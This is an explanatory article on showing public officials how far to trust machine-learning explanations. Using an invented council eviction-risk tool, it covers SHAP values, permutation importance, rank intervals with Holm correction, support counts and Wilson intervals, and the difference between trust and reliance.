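# Showing Public Officials How Far to Trust a Model's Explanation: Feature Ranks, Support Counts and Uncertainty

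## What does an explained prediction look like, and when does trust match reliability?

A predictive model is a computer program that finds patterns in past cases and uses them to estimate how likely an event is in a new case. Public agencies use these models to decide whom to help or inspect first when they cannot reach everyone. A probability alone gives an official little to check or dispute, so the software often adds an explanation, typically a short list of the factors that raised or lowered the estimate. Researchers call the study of such explanations explainable machine learning.

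Housing is one field where agencies have taken up these tools. For *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* (2024), Vajiac, Frey and colleagues worked with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on a model that picks the 100 tenants facing eviction who are most likely to need homelessness services within a year. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024) predicts court eviction filings for each property and tests how well the scores would direct caseworkers' visits. In Britain, the Centre for Homelessness Impact describes a council model for finding households at risk up to nine months ahead. In *New AI tool could help councils flag risks in social housing* (2026), Lepone reports that Cambridge authorities are developing a tool to find the council homes most likely to deteriorate and the tenants the damage would hurt most.

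### An invented council tool

The council in this example is fictional, and so are all its figures. Its housing team has a tool built from the records of 4,000 past tenancies. For each current tenancy the tool estimates the probability of eviction. It answers "yes" (at risk) at 50% or above and "no" below that. Under the answer the screen lists five factors: arrears history, benefit change, household size, repair complaints and recent bereavement. Each factor is a feature, which means one input to the model. For one household the screen might look like this:

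| Item on the screen | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average estimate over all tenancies | 30 |
| Arrears history | +16 |
| Benefit change | +8 |
| Recent bereavement | +5 |
| Household size | +3 |
| Repair complaints | −2 |
| Estimate for this household | 60 |

This explanation is local, meaning that it covers one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's average behaviour, which for the council would be a single ranking of the five features across all tenants. The two can differ without either being wrong. Bereavement ranks third for this household but could easily rank last globally, because most tenants have had no recent bereavement and the feature barely changes their estimates.

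### Where the numbers come from

The figures in the table are SHAP values. Soetewey, in *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations*, traces the method to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on cooperative games, which Lundberg and Lee applied to model predictions in 2017. Shapley asked how to divide a joint gain among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is already in the team. The same problem arises with features, since a benefit change may matter little for a tenant with no arrears but a great deal for one already behind with the rent.

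Suppose the tool used only arrears history and benefit change. If neither is known, the best estimate for the household is the average, 30%. The estimate is 42% if only arrears history is known, 34% if only the benefit change is known, and 54% if both are known. Arrears history therefore adds 12 points if it is considered first (from 30% to 42%) and 20 if it is considered second (from 34% to 54%). Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 16 points. The benefit change adds 4 points if it is considered first and 12 if second, so its SHAP value is 8. Together the two values make 24 points, the difference between 30% and 54%. SHAP values always add up to the difference between the average and the tool's estimate.

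With more features, the average covers every order in which they could be added. For p features, the gain from adding one feature to a group of s known features gets the weight s!(p − s − 1)!/p!, which is always one half when there are two features. Five features give 32 possible groups. If the council's other three features simply add their own amounts, arrears and benefit change keep their shares of 16 and 8, as in the table. To turn local values into a global ranking, an analyst usually drops the plus and minus signs and averages each feature's values over a chosen set of cases, called the explanation set.

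Permutation importance is calculated differently. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the documentation of the widely used programming library scikit-learn, defines it as the fall in a model's score when someone randomly shuffles one feature's values. Suppose the council's tool gives the right answer for 80 of 100 test tenancies. An analyst shuffles the arrears column, so that each household receives some other household's arrears history, and runs the tool again. If it is right only 71 times, arrears history has an importance of 9 cases in 100. If shuffling only the bereavement column reduces the number of right answers from 80 to 79, bereavement has an importance of 1 case in 100.

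SLDS LMU's *Introduction to Feature Importance*, a textbook chapter from a statistics group in Munich, traces the method to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU warn that a single shuffle can give an unusual result, so analysts should repeat it and average the results. They also warn that when features are correlated, shuffling one of them creates households that are very unlikely to exist, such as a tenant whose benefits stopped long ago but who owes nothing. The model then has to predict for cases unlike any in its records.

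SHAP values divide a prediction among the model's features, while permutation importance measures how much accuracy the model loses when a feature's values are shuffled. The two methods may rank the same five features differently, because a feature can change predictions a lot without making them more accurate. An officer who sees a list headed "most important factors" has to guess which method produced it. Neither method, in its basic form, shows how much the order might change with another 4,000 tenancies, or how many bereaved tenants the bereavement figure is based on.

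Both describe the model, and neither establishes a cause. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable machine learning for public policy*, describe a hospital model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a low risk of death. Asthma patients routinely received more intensive care, which the model had no information about. Someone who took the explanation as a medical finding would have concluded that asthma protects pneumonia patients from dying. An official could make a similar mistake with the −2 for repair complaints on the council's screen, because tenants who complain about repairs may simply be those who intend to stay.

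### Who reads the display, and what for

What counts as a good explanation depends on who has to use it. Amarasinghe and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user and five uses, based on work on over 100 projects with governments and nonprofits. The right-hand column applies their scheme to the council.

| Reader | Use | At the council |
|---|---|---|
| Model builders | Finding errors in the model | An analyst spots a feature that should not predict eviction |
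| Senior decision-makers and regulators | Deciding whether to adopt the model | The head of housing checks that the main factors make sense |
| Staff who act on predictions | Deciding whether to intervene | An officer accepts or overrules the "yes" for one household |
| Staff who act on predictions | Deciding how to intervene | The officer chooses between debt advice and help with a benefit claim |
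| People affected | Challenging or changing the outcome | A tenant disputes a wrong arrears record |

The easiest use of explanations to document is finding errors. In Allegheny County, Vajiac and colleagues noticed that one strong predictor of homelessness was whether the system had estimated a person's missing age. This was because programmes overwrote the age field whenever someone used a service, even after the prediction date, so the model was using information that would not have been available when it made a prediction.

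Mistaking a statistical contribution for a cause does the most harm when officers use explanations to choose an intervention. An officer who sees "benefit change +8" and arranges help with a claim is making this mistake. The benefit change may be a good lead, but the officer still has to find out whether it is this tenant's actual problem. Amarasinghe and colleagues knew of no study on using explanations to choose interventions in public administration when they wrote.

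Researchers have worked most on the decision whether to intervene, though mainly outside public policy. Amarasinghe and colleagues give an example in which 5% of all homes contain lead hazards, compared with 30% of the homes a model flags. Inspecting flagged homes finds hazards six times as often as inspecting homes at random, but 70% of the flagged homes have none. A useful model can therefore still need overruling more often than not, so inspectors need a way to tell which flags are correct.

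Most people in this position know their own field well but know little about machine learning. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a design framework for such users, lists twelve forms of explanation that require no technical knowledge. One is a list of feature contributions, and others show similar past cases or simple rules. The framework also includes supplementary information about the dataset and the model's performance, none of which appears on the council's screen.

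### Trust and reliance

Asking staff whether they trust a tool is of limited use for finding out whether its explanations work. Trust is a belief that the model can be depended on, while reliance is whether an officer follows the model's advice. An officer with forty cases and one afternoon may follow a tool she distrusts, and another may trust it but not have time to open it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the motives other than trust for relying on a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that feelings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on advice when they should.

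The standard statement of the distinction is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that grew out of research on aircraft, ships and factories. Its examples include both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than simply more trust. They took the term calibration from earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray, and used it to mean the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Calibrated trust is high where the model is usually right and low where it is often wrong.

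What officers do is easier to count than what they believe. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose the council's tool gives the right yes/no answer for 80 of 100 tenancies and the wrong one for the other 20. Because there are only two possible answers, an officer who rejects a wrong answer makes the right decision, and one who rejects a right answer makes the wrong decision. The council tries two displays.

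| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that staff accept | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers that staff accept (over-reliance) | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Right answers that staff reject (under-reliance) | 4 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Cases in which staff follow the tool | 90 | 78 |
| Correct final decisions | 76 + 6 = 82 | 72 + 14 = 86 |

Staff make four more correct decisions with display B than with display A, although they follow the tool's advice in twelve fewer cases. With display A, they do only slightly better than the 80 correct decisions they would have made by accepting every answer unread. A council that measured success by how often staff followed the tool's advice would have bought display A, the worse of the two.

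The best test of staff's trust is the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. That gap is 25 percentage points with display A (95% against 70%) and 60 with display B (90% against 30%). Lowering overall agreement does not necessarily widen it. If staff accepted 78% of answers, as with display B, but chose at random which ones to reject, then out of 100 answers they would on average accept about 62 of the 80 right ones and reject about 4 of the 20 wrong ones. They would make about 67 correct decisions, compared with 80 if they accepted every answer. Their acceptance rate would look well calibrated because it is close to the tool's 80% accuracy, but they would be accepting right and wrong answers equally often. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported how often people agreed with the AI, a figure that cannot show this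 gap.

The totals also treat all mistakes as equally bad. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that over-reliance is worse for community health workers, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and supervisors, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. Display B leads to eight fewer errors of over-reliance and four more of under-reliance, so by that argument its lead is larger than the totals show. It would lose the lead only if an error of under-reliance did more than twice as much harm as one of over-reliance. The health argument applies only partly to the council, because accepting a wrong "no" and rejecting a right "yes" both leave a family at risk and without help. The council should therefore also count mistaken yeses and mistaken noes separately.

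The table also cannot show why an officer accepted an answer. She may have weighed the tool's advice, or she may have reached the same view before seeing it. To tell which, the council would have to record her judgement before showing her the advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) has such a record for teams in a question-answering game. AI advice misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped. Some strong teams relied on the advice too little and some weak teams relied on it too much, which suggests that one display may need to correct under-reliance in some staff and over-reliance in others.

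To reject the wrong answers and keep the right ones, staff need to know where the tool tends to fail. Lee and See use "specificity of trust" to describe trust in particular functions and situations rather than in the system as a whole. The Allegheny model's reliability differs widely between groups of tenants. About 20 of the 100 people on its list went on to use homelessness services within the year, compared with about 2 in 100 of all tenants facing eviction. The list included 55% of the tenants who had been homeless before and became so again, but only 4% of those who became homeless for the first time. Choosing names at random would include around 2% of everyone who becomes homeless. About half of the people who lose their homes are in the first-time group. If a tenant with no history of homelessness is not on the list, a caseworker can infer almost nothing from that, however good the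 model's average results are.

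## How certain is a ranking of important features?

Suppose the council's head of housing wants one list of the features that matter most across all tenancies. An analyst could make it by averaging the sizes of the SHAP values over an explanation set, but a colleague who picked different tenancies might get a different order. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, measured how often this happens with a model that predicts demand for shared bicycles in Washington, D.C. They kept the model fixed, drew 1,000 samples of 50 cases each, and ranked the seven features in every sample. The most common order appeared in 69.4% of the samples. In another 29.1%, the month and whether it was a working day swapped places, so an analyst with only one sample of 50 would have had about a three in ten chance of reporting that second order.

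### What can change the order

Rankings are uncertain partly because of the choice of cases and partly because of chance in the explainer, the software that calculates the importances. Exact SHAP values for five features require 32 groups of features, but 20 features make more than a million groups, so the software often tries a random selection. Two runs on the same household can then give different rankings. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) develops tests for this kind of error.

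The tool might also have relied on different features if the council had trained it on a different 4,000 tenancies. Even with the same records, equally accurate models can use the features differently. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023), in *But Are You Sure?*, calculate intervals that account for both problems. The analyst also has to choose an explanation method, and none of these three papers gives an interval that accounts for that choice.

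| Source of uncertainty | How an analyst could see it | Method designed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the explanation set | Draw other cases | Neuhof and Benjamini |
| Random approximation | Run the explainer again | Goldwasser and Hooker |
| Training data | Train the model on other records | Marx and colleagues; also Neuhof and Benjamini, if the analyst trains many models |
| Choice among equally accurate models | Explain several of them | Marx and colleagues, within one type of model |
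| Choice of explanation method | Apply several methods to one model | None of the three |

### From single cases to rank intervals

Neuhof and Benjamini's method gives each feature a rank interval, the range of ranks it could have given sampling error. The council's analyst could, for example, apply it to an explanation set of 400 tenancies.

1. **Average the importances.** Over the 400 tenancies, the average sizes of the SHAP values are 9.0 percentage points for arrears history, 2.8 for benefit change, 2.4 for household size, 2.0 for repair complaints and 1.6 for recent bereavement.

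2. **Test every pair of features.** Within each tenancy the analyst subtracts one feature's importance from the other's. The average difference, divided by its standard error, shows how large the lead is compared with the variation expected from sampling. If the differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error is 4/√400, or 0.2 points. Benefit change leads repair complaints by 0.8 points, which is four standard errors. If benefit change were really no more important, a lead that large would turn up about 4 times in 100,000. This probability is the p-value. Benefit change leads household size by only 0.4 points, or two standard errors, and the p-value is 2.3%.

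3. **Correct for the number of tests.** Five features make ten pairs, and the method tests each pair in both directions, which makes 20 tests. If 20 independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would go wrong 64% of the time. Holm's procedure, a standard correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on, and stops at the first result above 5%. Seven of the council's pairs pass. The next p-value is 2.3%, which becomes 30% when multiplied by 13, so the remaining three pairs stay undecided.

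4. **Count wins and losses.** Arrears history beats all four other features. Benefit change beats repair complaints and bereavement, and household size beats bereavement.

5. **Read off the intervals.** A feature's best possible place is one plus the number of features that beat it. Its worst possible place is five minus the number of features it beats.

| Feature | Beaten by | Beats | Possible places |
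|---|---|---|---|
| Arrears history | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Benefit change | 1 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Household size | 1 | 1 | 2–4 |
| Repair complaints | 2 | 0 | 3–5 |
| Recent bereavement | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |

Here rank 1 means the most important feature. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) also puts rank 1 at the top and uses the same counting rule to rank Australian political parties. Neuhof and Benjamini number ranks in the opposite direction, so the most important of five features has rank 5.

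The rule works because every feature's real place lies inside its interval if all seven wins are true. Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false win to 5% or less, so the 95% guarantee applies to all five intervals together, which statisticians call simultaneous coverage. The guarantee still holds if the analyst picks out the top features after seeing the results. Anyone who wants the three most important features can list every feature whose best possible place is third or higher. For the council, that list has four features, because repair complaints might be third.

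Without the correction, all ten pairs would have passed at the 5% level and the list would have looked exact. With the correction, three of them fail. The council could separate all five features with more data. About 720 tenancies would be enough if the averages and the standard deviation stayed the same.

A ranking can be uncertain in the middle but not at its ends. In Neuhof and Benjamini's worked example with 50 bicycle cases, at the 90% level, hour and year held the first two places, and weather and day held the last two. Temperature could be third or fourth, working day third to fifth, and month fourth or fifth. An official who saw these intervals could rely on four of the seven places, even though the full order often changed from sample to sample.

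The method can also measure the effect of retraining. Neuhof and Benjamini trained the same kind of model on different samples of 3,000 criminal records from Broward County. The models were about equally accurate. They then treated each model as one observation, as the council example does with each tenancy. With ten models, the intervals showed that the order of the features was still uncertain. These intervals describe the average over many retrained models, so the model an agency uses may rank its features differently.

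### When the intervals are too wide or too narrow

Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals are usually wider than they need to be. In most of their simulations, all the intervals were correct at once almost 100% of the time, when the target was 90%. The intervals are much less reliable when a few cases have extremely large importances. In one such simulation, with 30 features and Holm's correction, they were all correct only 8% of the time with 100 cases and 1% with 3,000. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend replacing the ordinary paired test with a robust one for data like this. The council should check bereavement for this problem, since its importance may be close to zero for most tenants and very large for a few.

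The intervals also depend on what the analyst counts as one independent case. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show this in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, using 15 language models tested on questions in 57 subjects. When they treated every combination of a question and a prompt wording as a separate case, the models' places were clearly distinct. When they treated each subject as one case, the intervals overlapped and three models could have been fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses, but only the second allowed for the chance that new subjects would favour other models. The council would face the same choice if its 400 tenancies came from eight housing estates. Treating each tenancy as a separate case might be reasonable for a ranking that applies to those estates, but it would probably make the intervals too narrow for a ranking meant to apply to other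 estates.

With enough cases, even a trivial difference gives a feature its own rank. To prevent this, the same paper suggests an indifference margin, a difference too small to matter in practice. If the council set the margin at 0.5 points, benefit change would no longer beat repair complaints, because its lead of 0.8 points is not reliably larger than 0.5. Household size would no longer beat bereavement either. The intervals would become wider, but each remaining win would reflect a difference that matters to the council.

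### Why ranking resampled data fails

A simpler approach is to rank the features in resampled data, using a method called the bootstrap. The analyst draws 400 tenancies at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and ranks the features in this new set. After repeating this a thousand times, the analyst reports the range of ranks each feature held, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%. The bootstrap works well for many averages, but it is unreliable for ranks when features are tied or nearly tied.

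In the council's data, benefit change is two standard errors ahead of household size, so it would stay ahead in about 97.7% of the resamples. The 2.3% in which it falls behind are among the discarded extremes, as are the reversals in the other two undecided pairs. The analyst would therefore report exact places from 1 to 5, whereas the pairwise method gives 1, 2–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–5.

Bootstrap intervals for ranks can be too narrow because resamples vary around the original sample, including whatever luck put one feature ahead in it. If all five features were equally important, no order would be correct, and a valid interval for each would have to run from 1 to 5. But a feature that happened to come last in the 400 tenancies would also come last or nearly last in most resamples, so its interval would probably leave out first place. Hall and Miller (2009) proved in *Using the bootstrap to quantify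 the authority of an empirical ranking* that, with ties, the standard bootstrap can misjudge the spread of ranks however large the sample is. Bazylik and colleagues explain that the chance that the interval contains the true rank falls towards zero as the number of tied items grows.

The bootstrap is safe if the analyst uses it on the differences between features and then counts wins and losses as before, but it can be less precise. In Bazylik and colleagues' survey data from Greater Melbourne, bootstrap intervals of this kind ranked the Greens anywhere from third to seventh. The researchers' exact method, designed for counts of votes, ranked the party fourth.

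### Is the explanation of one household stable?

Goldwasser and Hooker's tests show how many of the top places in a ranking an analyst can trust when the explainer works by random sampling. Each estimated SHAP value is an average over random groups of features, so it has a standard error. The test compares the top feature with every rival and accounts for the analyst choosing that feature after seeing the scores. When the second-ranked feature is the closest rival, the top feature's lead over it must exceed 1.96 standard errors of the difference at the 5% level. If the top feature passes, the analyst tests the second feature against all those below it, and continues down the ranking until a test fails.

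The council's software can calculate its five SHAP values exactly. If it instead estimated them by sampling, with a standard error of 1 point each, the standard error of a difference would be √2, or about 1.4 points. For the household with a 60% estimate, arrears history leads benefit change by 8 points, which easily passes the test. Benefit change leads bereavement by 3 points, or 2.1 standard errors, which also passes. Bereavement leads household size by 2 points, or 1.4 standard errors, which fails, so only the first two places in the ranking are stable.

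A second test ignores the order within the top group and checks only whether it contains the right features. The council's top three would fail this test, because household size might belong there instead of bereavement. The council could address this with more computing and no new tenancies. Nearly doubling the number of random groups would raise the 2-point lead to 1.96 standard errors. Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithm applies this idea by taking extra samples only for the features whose order is in doubt.

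They checked the tests on 30 cases from each of five datasets, running the explainer 50 times per case. The error rate never exceeded the permitted level. However, they could not verify even the top feature at the 5% level in over 25% of the cases from a German credit dataset with 20 features. An official who read the top feature as "the main reason" would often have been relying on a random result.

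Goldwasser and Hooker criticise Neuhof and Benjamini's approach because correcting for every pair of features makes real differences harder to detect. On the German data, Goldwasser and Hooker's method usually verified more of the top places. Their tests also work for global averages, but require the errors in different features' scores to be independent. Neuhof and Benjamini avoid that requirement by comparing the features within each case, and they give every feature an interval. Goldwasser and Hooker's method is probably the better choice for a screen that shows only the top two or three factors, but an analyst who has to report the whole list needs Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals.

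### Would the best model use the same features?

Marx and colleagues want to know how important a feature is in the best possible model. The model an agency trains is only an estimate of that model. They offer three ways to calculate an interval for this importance, so an analyst can see whether two features' intervals overlap.

The first way to measure this uncertainty is to keep every model of a given type whose error is close to the lowest found, and report the smallest and largest importance they give each feature. The second is Bayesian. The analyst states in advance which models are plausible, updates that judgment with the data, samples models from the result and explains each one. The third, called conformal, uses simulation. The analyst invents a plausible "true" model, generates outcomes from it, trains a new model on those outcomes and records how far the new model's explanation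 is from the known truth. After many rounds, the analyst uses the typical distance as the margin around the real model's explanation.

They tested all three on artificial data with three features, two of them almost identical, and compared the results with the obvious alternative of retraining the model many times and reporting the spread.

| Method | Intervals containing the true importance (target 95%) | Average width |
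|---|---|---|
| Retraining and reporting the spread | 51% | 0.25 |
| All models with nearly the lowest error | 100% | 3.93 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |

Simple retraining gave the narrowest intervals, which missed the true value about half the time. When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can divide the credit between them in much the same wrong way each time it is retrained, so the explanations agree but are still wrong. This could happen to a council whose tenants often fall into arrears just after a benefit change.

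The better methods depend on their assumptions. When Marx and colleagues gave the Bayesian method a wrong starting assumption about the average model, its intervals contained the true value only 75% of the time. The first method needs no such assumption, but its intervals are about four times as wide, so they would rarely be enough to rank the council's middle features.

### When equally good models and methods disagree

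Different types of model can disagree about which features matter most, however much data an agency collects. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of models that made the same predictions, in 93,510 pairwise comparisons across 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For the council's five features, it would be 0.4 if arrears history fell from first to fourth and the three features below it each moved up one place.

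Models of the same type mostly agreed, but a tree-based model and a linear model often disagreed. A basic linear model adds the same amount to its score for a benefit change whether or not the tenant has arrears. A tree-based model can learn that the change matters more for tenants in arrears, and its SHAP values divide this joint effect between the two features. Thackshanaramana proves that if the outcome depends on such combinations of features, more data will not remove the disagreement between the two types.

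Explanation methods also disagree about a single model. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). Sarpong and Commey argue that the methods disagree because they calculate different quantities. The quantities differ partly because the methods treat unknown features differently.

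Suppose the council's model doesn't use repair complaints, but tenants in arrears rarely complain. One version of SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from tenants in general, and it gives repair complaints a value of zero. Another version uses only tenants who match the household on the features already known. Learning that a tenant has complained then makes arrears less likely and lowers the expected estimate, so repair complaints get a negative value even though the model doesn't use them. Both calculations are correct, but an auditor checking whether the model uses a forbidden feature needs the first version.

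The result also depends on which population the analyst assumes when filling in the unknown features. Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues (2024), in *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning*, explained a decision tree's predictions for 20 California housing records. They used five samples of the data to estimate how common each feature value was, then checked whether the ranking changed within the estimates' margin of error. With samples of 12.8% of the data, the full ranking was still uncertain for 10 of the 20 records. With samples half that size, the top three features were uncertain for four records.

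An analyst cannot average such differences away as if they were sampling error. The council has to decide which question it is asking and choose the method to suit. It can also rank the features in a few equally accurate models of different types and see which ones stay near the top in all of them.

### Errors that no interval reveals

All these methods assume that the records measure the right outcome. Suppose the council's records count an eviction only if the landlord went to court. If tenants moved out under pressure before a hearing, their tenancies are then recorded as successful, and the model learns to predict court action instead of the loss of a home. With 40,000 tenancies the analyst could get very narrow intervals, but they would still describe the wrong outcome.

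A faulty model can have a stable ranking. The overwritten ages in the Allegheny County data, which gave the model information from after the prediction date, could have ranked high with a narrow interval. The explainer can also add bias, because it tests the model on altered cases that may look nothing like real ones. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that neural networks' probabilities become unreliable on such cases and distort the feature importances. Repeating the explanation would reproduce the distortion. They propose adjusting the model's probabilities on altered cases before calculating the explanation.

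Even if the interval around a feature's rank is narrow, the feature may not cause the outcome. Marx and colleagues warn that even an explanation of the true model would not, in general, have causal implications. To find out whether paying off arrears prevents evictions, the council would have to compare tenants who received the payment with similar tenants who did not, ideally by choosing at random who receives it first.

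## What does a support count tell the reader?

A rank interval shows how far a feature could move in the list, but not how many past tenancies support a line such as "Recent bereavement +5". An officer might want that number, the support count, before acting on the line. The council could calculate it in several ways, and the largest result could be a thousand times the smallest.

Suppose the tool is a random forest, a model that averages the estimates of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the past tenancies by a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the tenant owed more than two months' rent, until they end up in small groups called leaves. A tree's estimate for a new household is the share of tenancies in its leaf that ended in eviction. For the household with the 60% estimate, the council could truthfully print any of these numbers next to the bereavement line:

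| What the council counts | Number |
|---|---|
| All tenancies in the training data | 4,000 |
| Tenancies that ended in eviction | 1,200 |
| Tenancies in the explanation set for the global ranking | 400 |
| Tenancies with a recent bereavement | 120 |
| Tenancies with a recent bereavement that ended in eviction | 48 |
| Tenancies that fit the rule "recent bereavement and over two months' arrears" | 35 |
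| Tenancies in this household's leaf, in one of the trees | 4 |

The total of 4,000 is the same for every household and every factor, so an officer cannot use it to tell that a case is unusual. The 400 relates to the global ranking, not to what the model learned about bereavement. The 120, of which 48 (40%) ended in eviction, is the closest to a count for the feature. The 4 applies to the household's estimate in one tree, and another tree in the same forest might put the household in a leaf of 60. Strictly, none of these is a count for the +5, because a SHAP value compares estimates from many leaves. A council that prints "based on N cases" therefore has to state which cases it means.

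In Rotterdam, the total would have been badly misleading. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data. Age was by far the most important feature, and being young raised a person's score. A representative dataset would have included about 880 people under 27, but the training data had 52. The newsroom's percentages imply a total of roughly 12,700 records. Showing that total next to "age" would have been accurate, but the relevant count for a 24-year-old was 52. The city no longer uses the model, according to the Municipality of Rotterdam's *reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register.

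Analysts can also mistake a sum of weights for a count of cases. XGBoost, a widely used library for tree-based models, limits how small a leaf can be by setting a minimum sum of weights. According to its documentation, this sum equals the number of cases only in linear regression. In *Feature Importance Cover*, a thread on the library's forum, a user with 3,000 cases found that the first split in a tree had a "cover" of only 1,500, although every case passes through that split.

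### Why 3 in 4 is weaker evidence than 300 in 400

In the household's leaf, three of the four tenancies ended in eviction. If 300 of 400 had, the share would also be 75%, but the council would know much more about the true rate. A confidence interval shows this difference in certainty. The simplest formula is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 3 of 4, it gives an impossible range of 33% to 117%. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, works better in small samples.

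It includes every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed share. If the true rate were 30%, the standard error for four tenancies would be √(0.3 × 0.7/4), or about 23 points, and 1.96 standard errors would be 45 points. The observed 75% is exactly 45 points above 30%, so 30% is about the lowest rate that fits. For an observed share p among n cases, with z = 1.96, the two limits are:

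(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Evictions among similar tenancies | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 30–95% |
| 12 of 16 | 75% | 51–90% |
| 300 of 400 | 75% | 71–79% |

Three evictions in four tenancies are consistent with a true rate above or below the tool's 50% cut-off. Twelve in sixteen is the same proportion, but the larger count is just enough to put the whole interval above the cut-off.

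These intervals assume that somebody chose the group before looking at the outcomes. But tree-building software uses the outcomes to choose groups, searching for questions that separate high outcomes from low ones, so some of the groups it finds are partly due to chance. Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021), in *Tree-Values*, measured the effect on simulated data with numerical outcomes. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average for 89% of groups after one split, 65% after two and 71% after three. Their corrected intervals reached 95%, but could be extremely wide when the tree was unstable. The council could instead set some tenancies aside before training and count the outcomes of those that fall in each leaf. The Wilson interval would then be valid, although a leaf with four training tenancies might receive only one reserved tenancy or none.

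Small leaves also do worse in practice. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) cites earlier experiments in which rules and leaves that covered few training cases had a much higher error rate than large ones. According to *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning* (2011), small leaves account for most of a model's errors despite handling few of its decisions, but removing them all makes other parts of the model worse.

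### From leaf counts to SHAP values

A small leaf makes the SHAP values uncertain as well as the estimate. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate by how much. They keep the tree's questions fixed and add a few imaginary cases with unknown outcomes to its leaves. If a leaf has n evictions among N tenancies and receives m extra cases, its share is lowest when none of the extra cases ends in eviction and highest when all of them do:

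n/(N + m) to (n + m)/(N + m)

With two extra cases, 3 of 4 could become anything from 3/6 to 5/6 (50–83%), while 300 of 400 could only become 300/402 to 302/402 (74.6–75.1%).

These ranges show how much a fixed number of new cases could change the share, and they are not confidence intervals. Their width is inversely proportional to the number of cases in the leaf, while a confidence interval shrinks only with the square root of that number. For the leaf of 400, the Wilson interval is about 17 times as wide, so an officer who read "74.6–75.1%" as the margin of error would be far too confident.

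The ranges carry over to SHAP values because each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the shares in the leaves. The weights depend on the tree's questions, the household and the population used for comparison, but not on the shares. Suppose a council has 40 past tenancies and a tree with one question, whether the tenant has serious arrears. Of the 4 tenancies with serious arrears, 3 ended in eviction (75%), and so did 9 of the other 36 (25%). The average is 30%, so for a household with serious arrears the SHAP value is 75 − 30 = 45 points. Because the average is 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 25, the same value can be written as 0.9 × (75 − 25).

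The user chooses only the total number of extra cases. An algorithm finds the lowest possible SHAP value by putting each extra case in the leaf where it lowers the value most, and the highest by putting each where it raises the value most. Here both extra cases go to the leaf of four. Its share falls to 50% or rises to 83%, and the SHAP value ranges from 22.5 to 52.5 points. With 4,000 tenancies in the same proportions, the range would be 44.7 to 45.1. A milder version places the extra cases at random and averages the limits, which gives narrower ranges.

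Two features can keep their order even if their ranges overlap, because the same leaf shares might never give the higher-ranked feature its lowest value and the lower-ranked feature its highest. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the range of the difference between the two features. If the lower limit of that range is above zero, the order holds for that number of extra cases. In their experiments, they used a simpler and stricter test, checking only whether the two features' ranges overlapped.

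One experiment, which explained a decision tree's predictions of diabetes, included two extra cases. For a patient whom the tree classed as non-diabetic, blood glucose had an absolute SHAP value of 0.137 and body mass index 0.130. Their ranges, 0.133–0.141 and 0.122–0.135, overlapped, so either could have been the top factor. Age came third, and its range of 0.053–0.073 was below both, so glucose and body mass index were still the top two. For a patient whom the tree classed as diabetic, glucose was clearly first.

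Zhu and colleagues then retrained models 100 times on resampled data from four datasets to check whether the features with wide ranges were also the ones whose SHAP values varied most. The rank correlation was 0.80–0.92 for random forests but only 0.36–0.57 for single trees. A likely reason is that retraining can change a single tree's questions, which the method holds fixed, whereas a forest averages out many such changes. The correlations compare only the order of the features, so they do not show that the ranges are wide enough.

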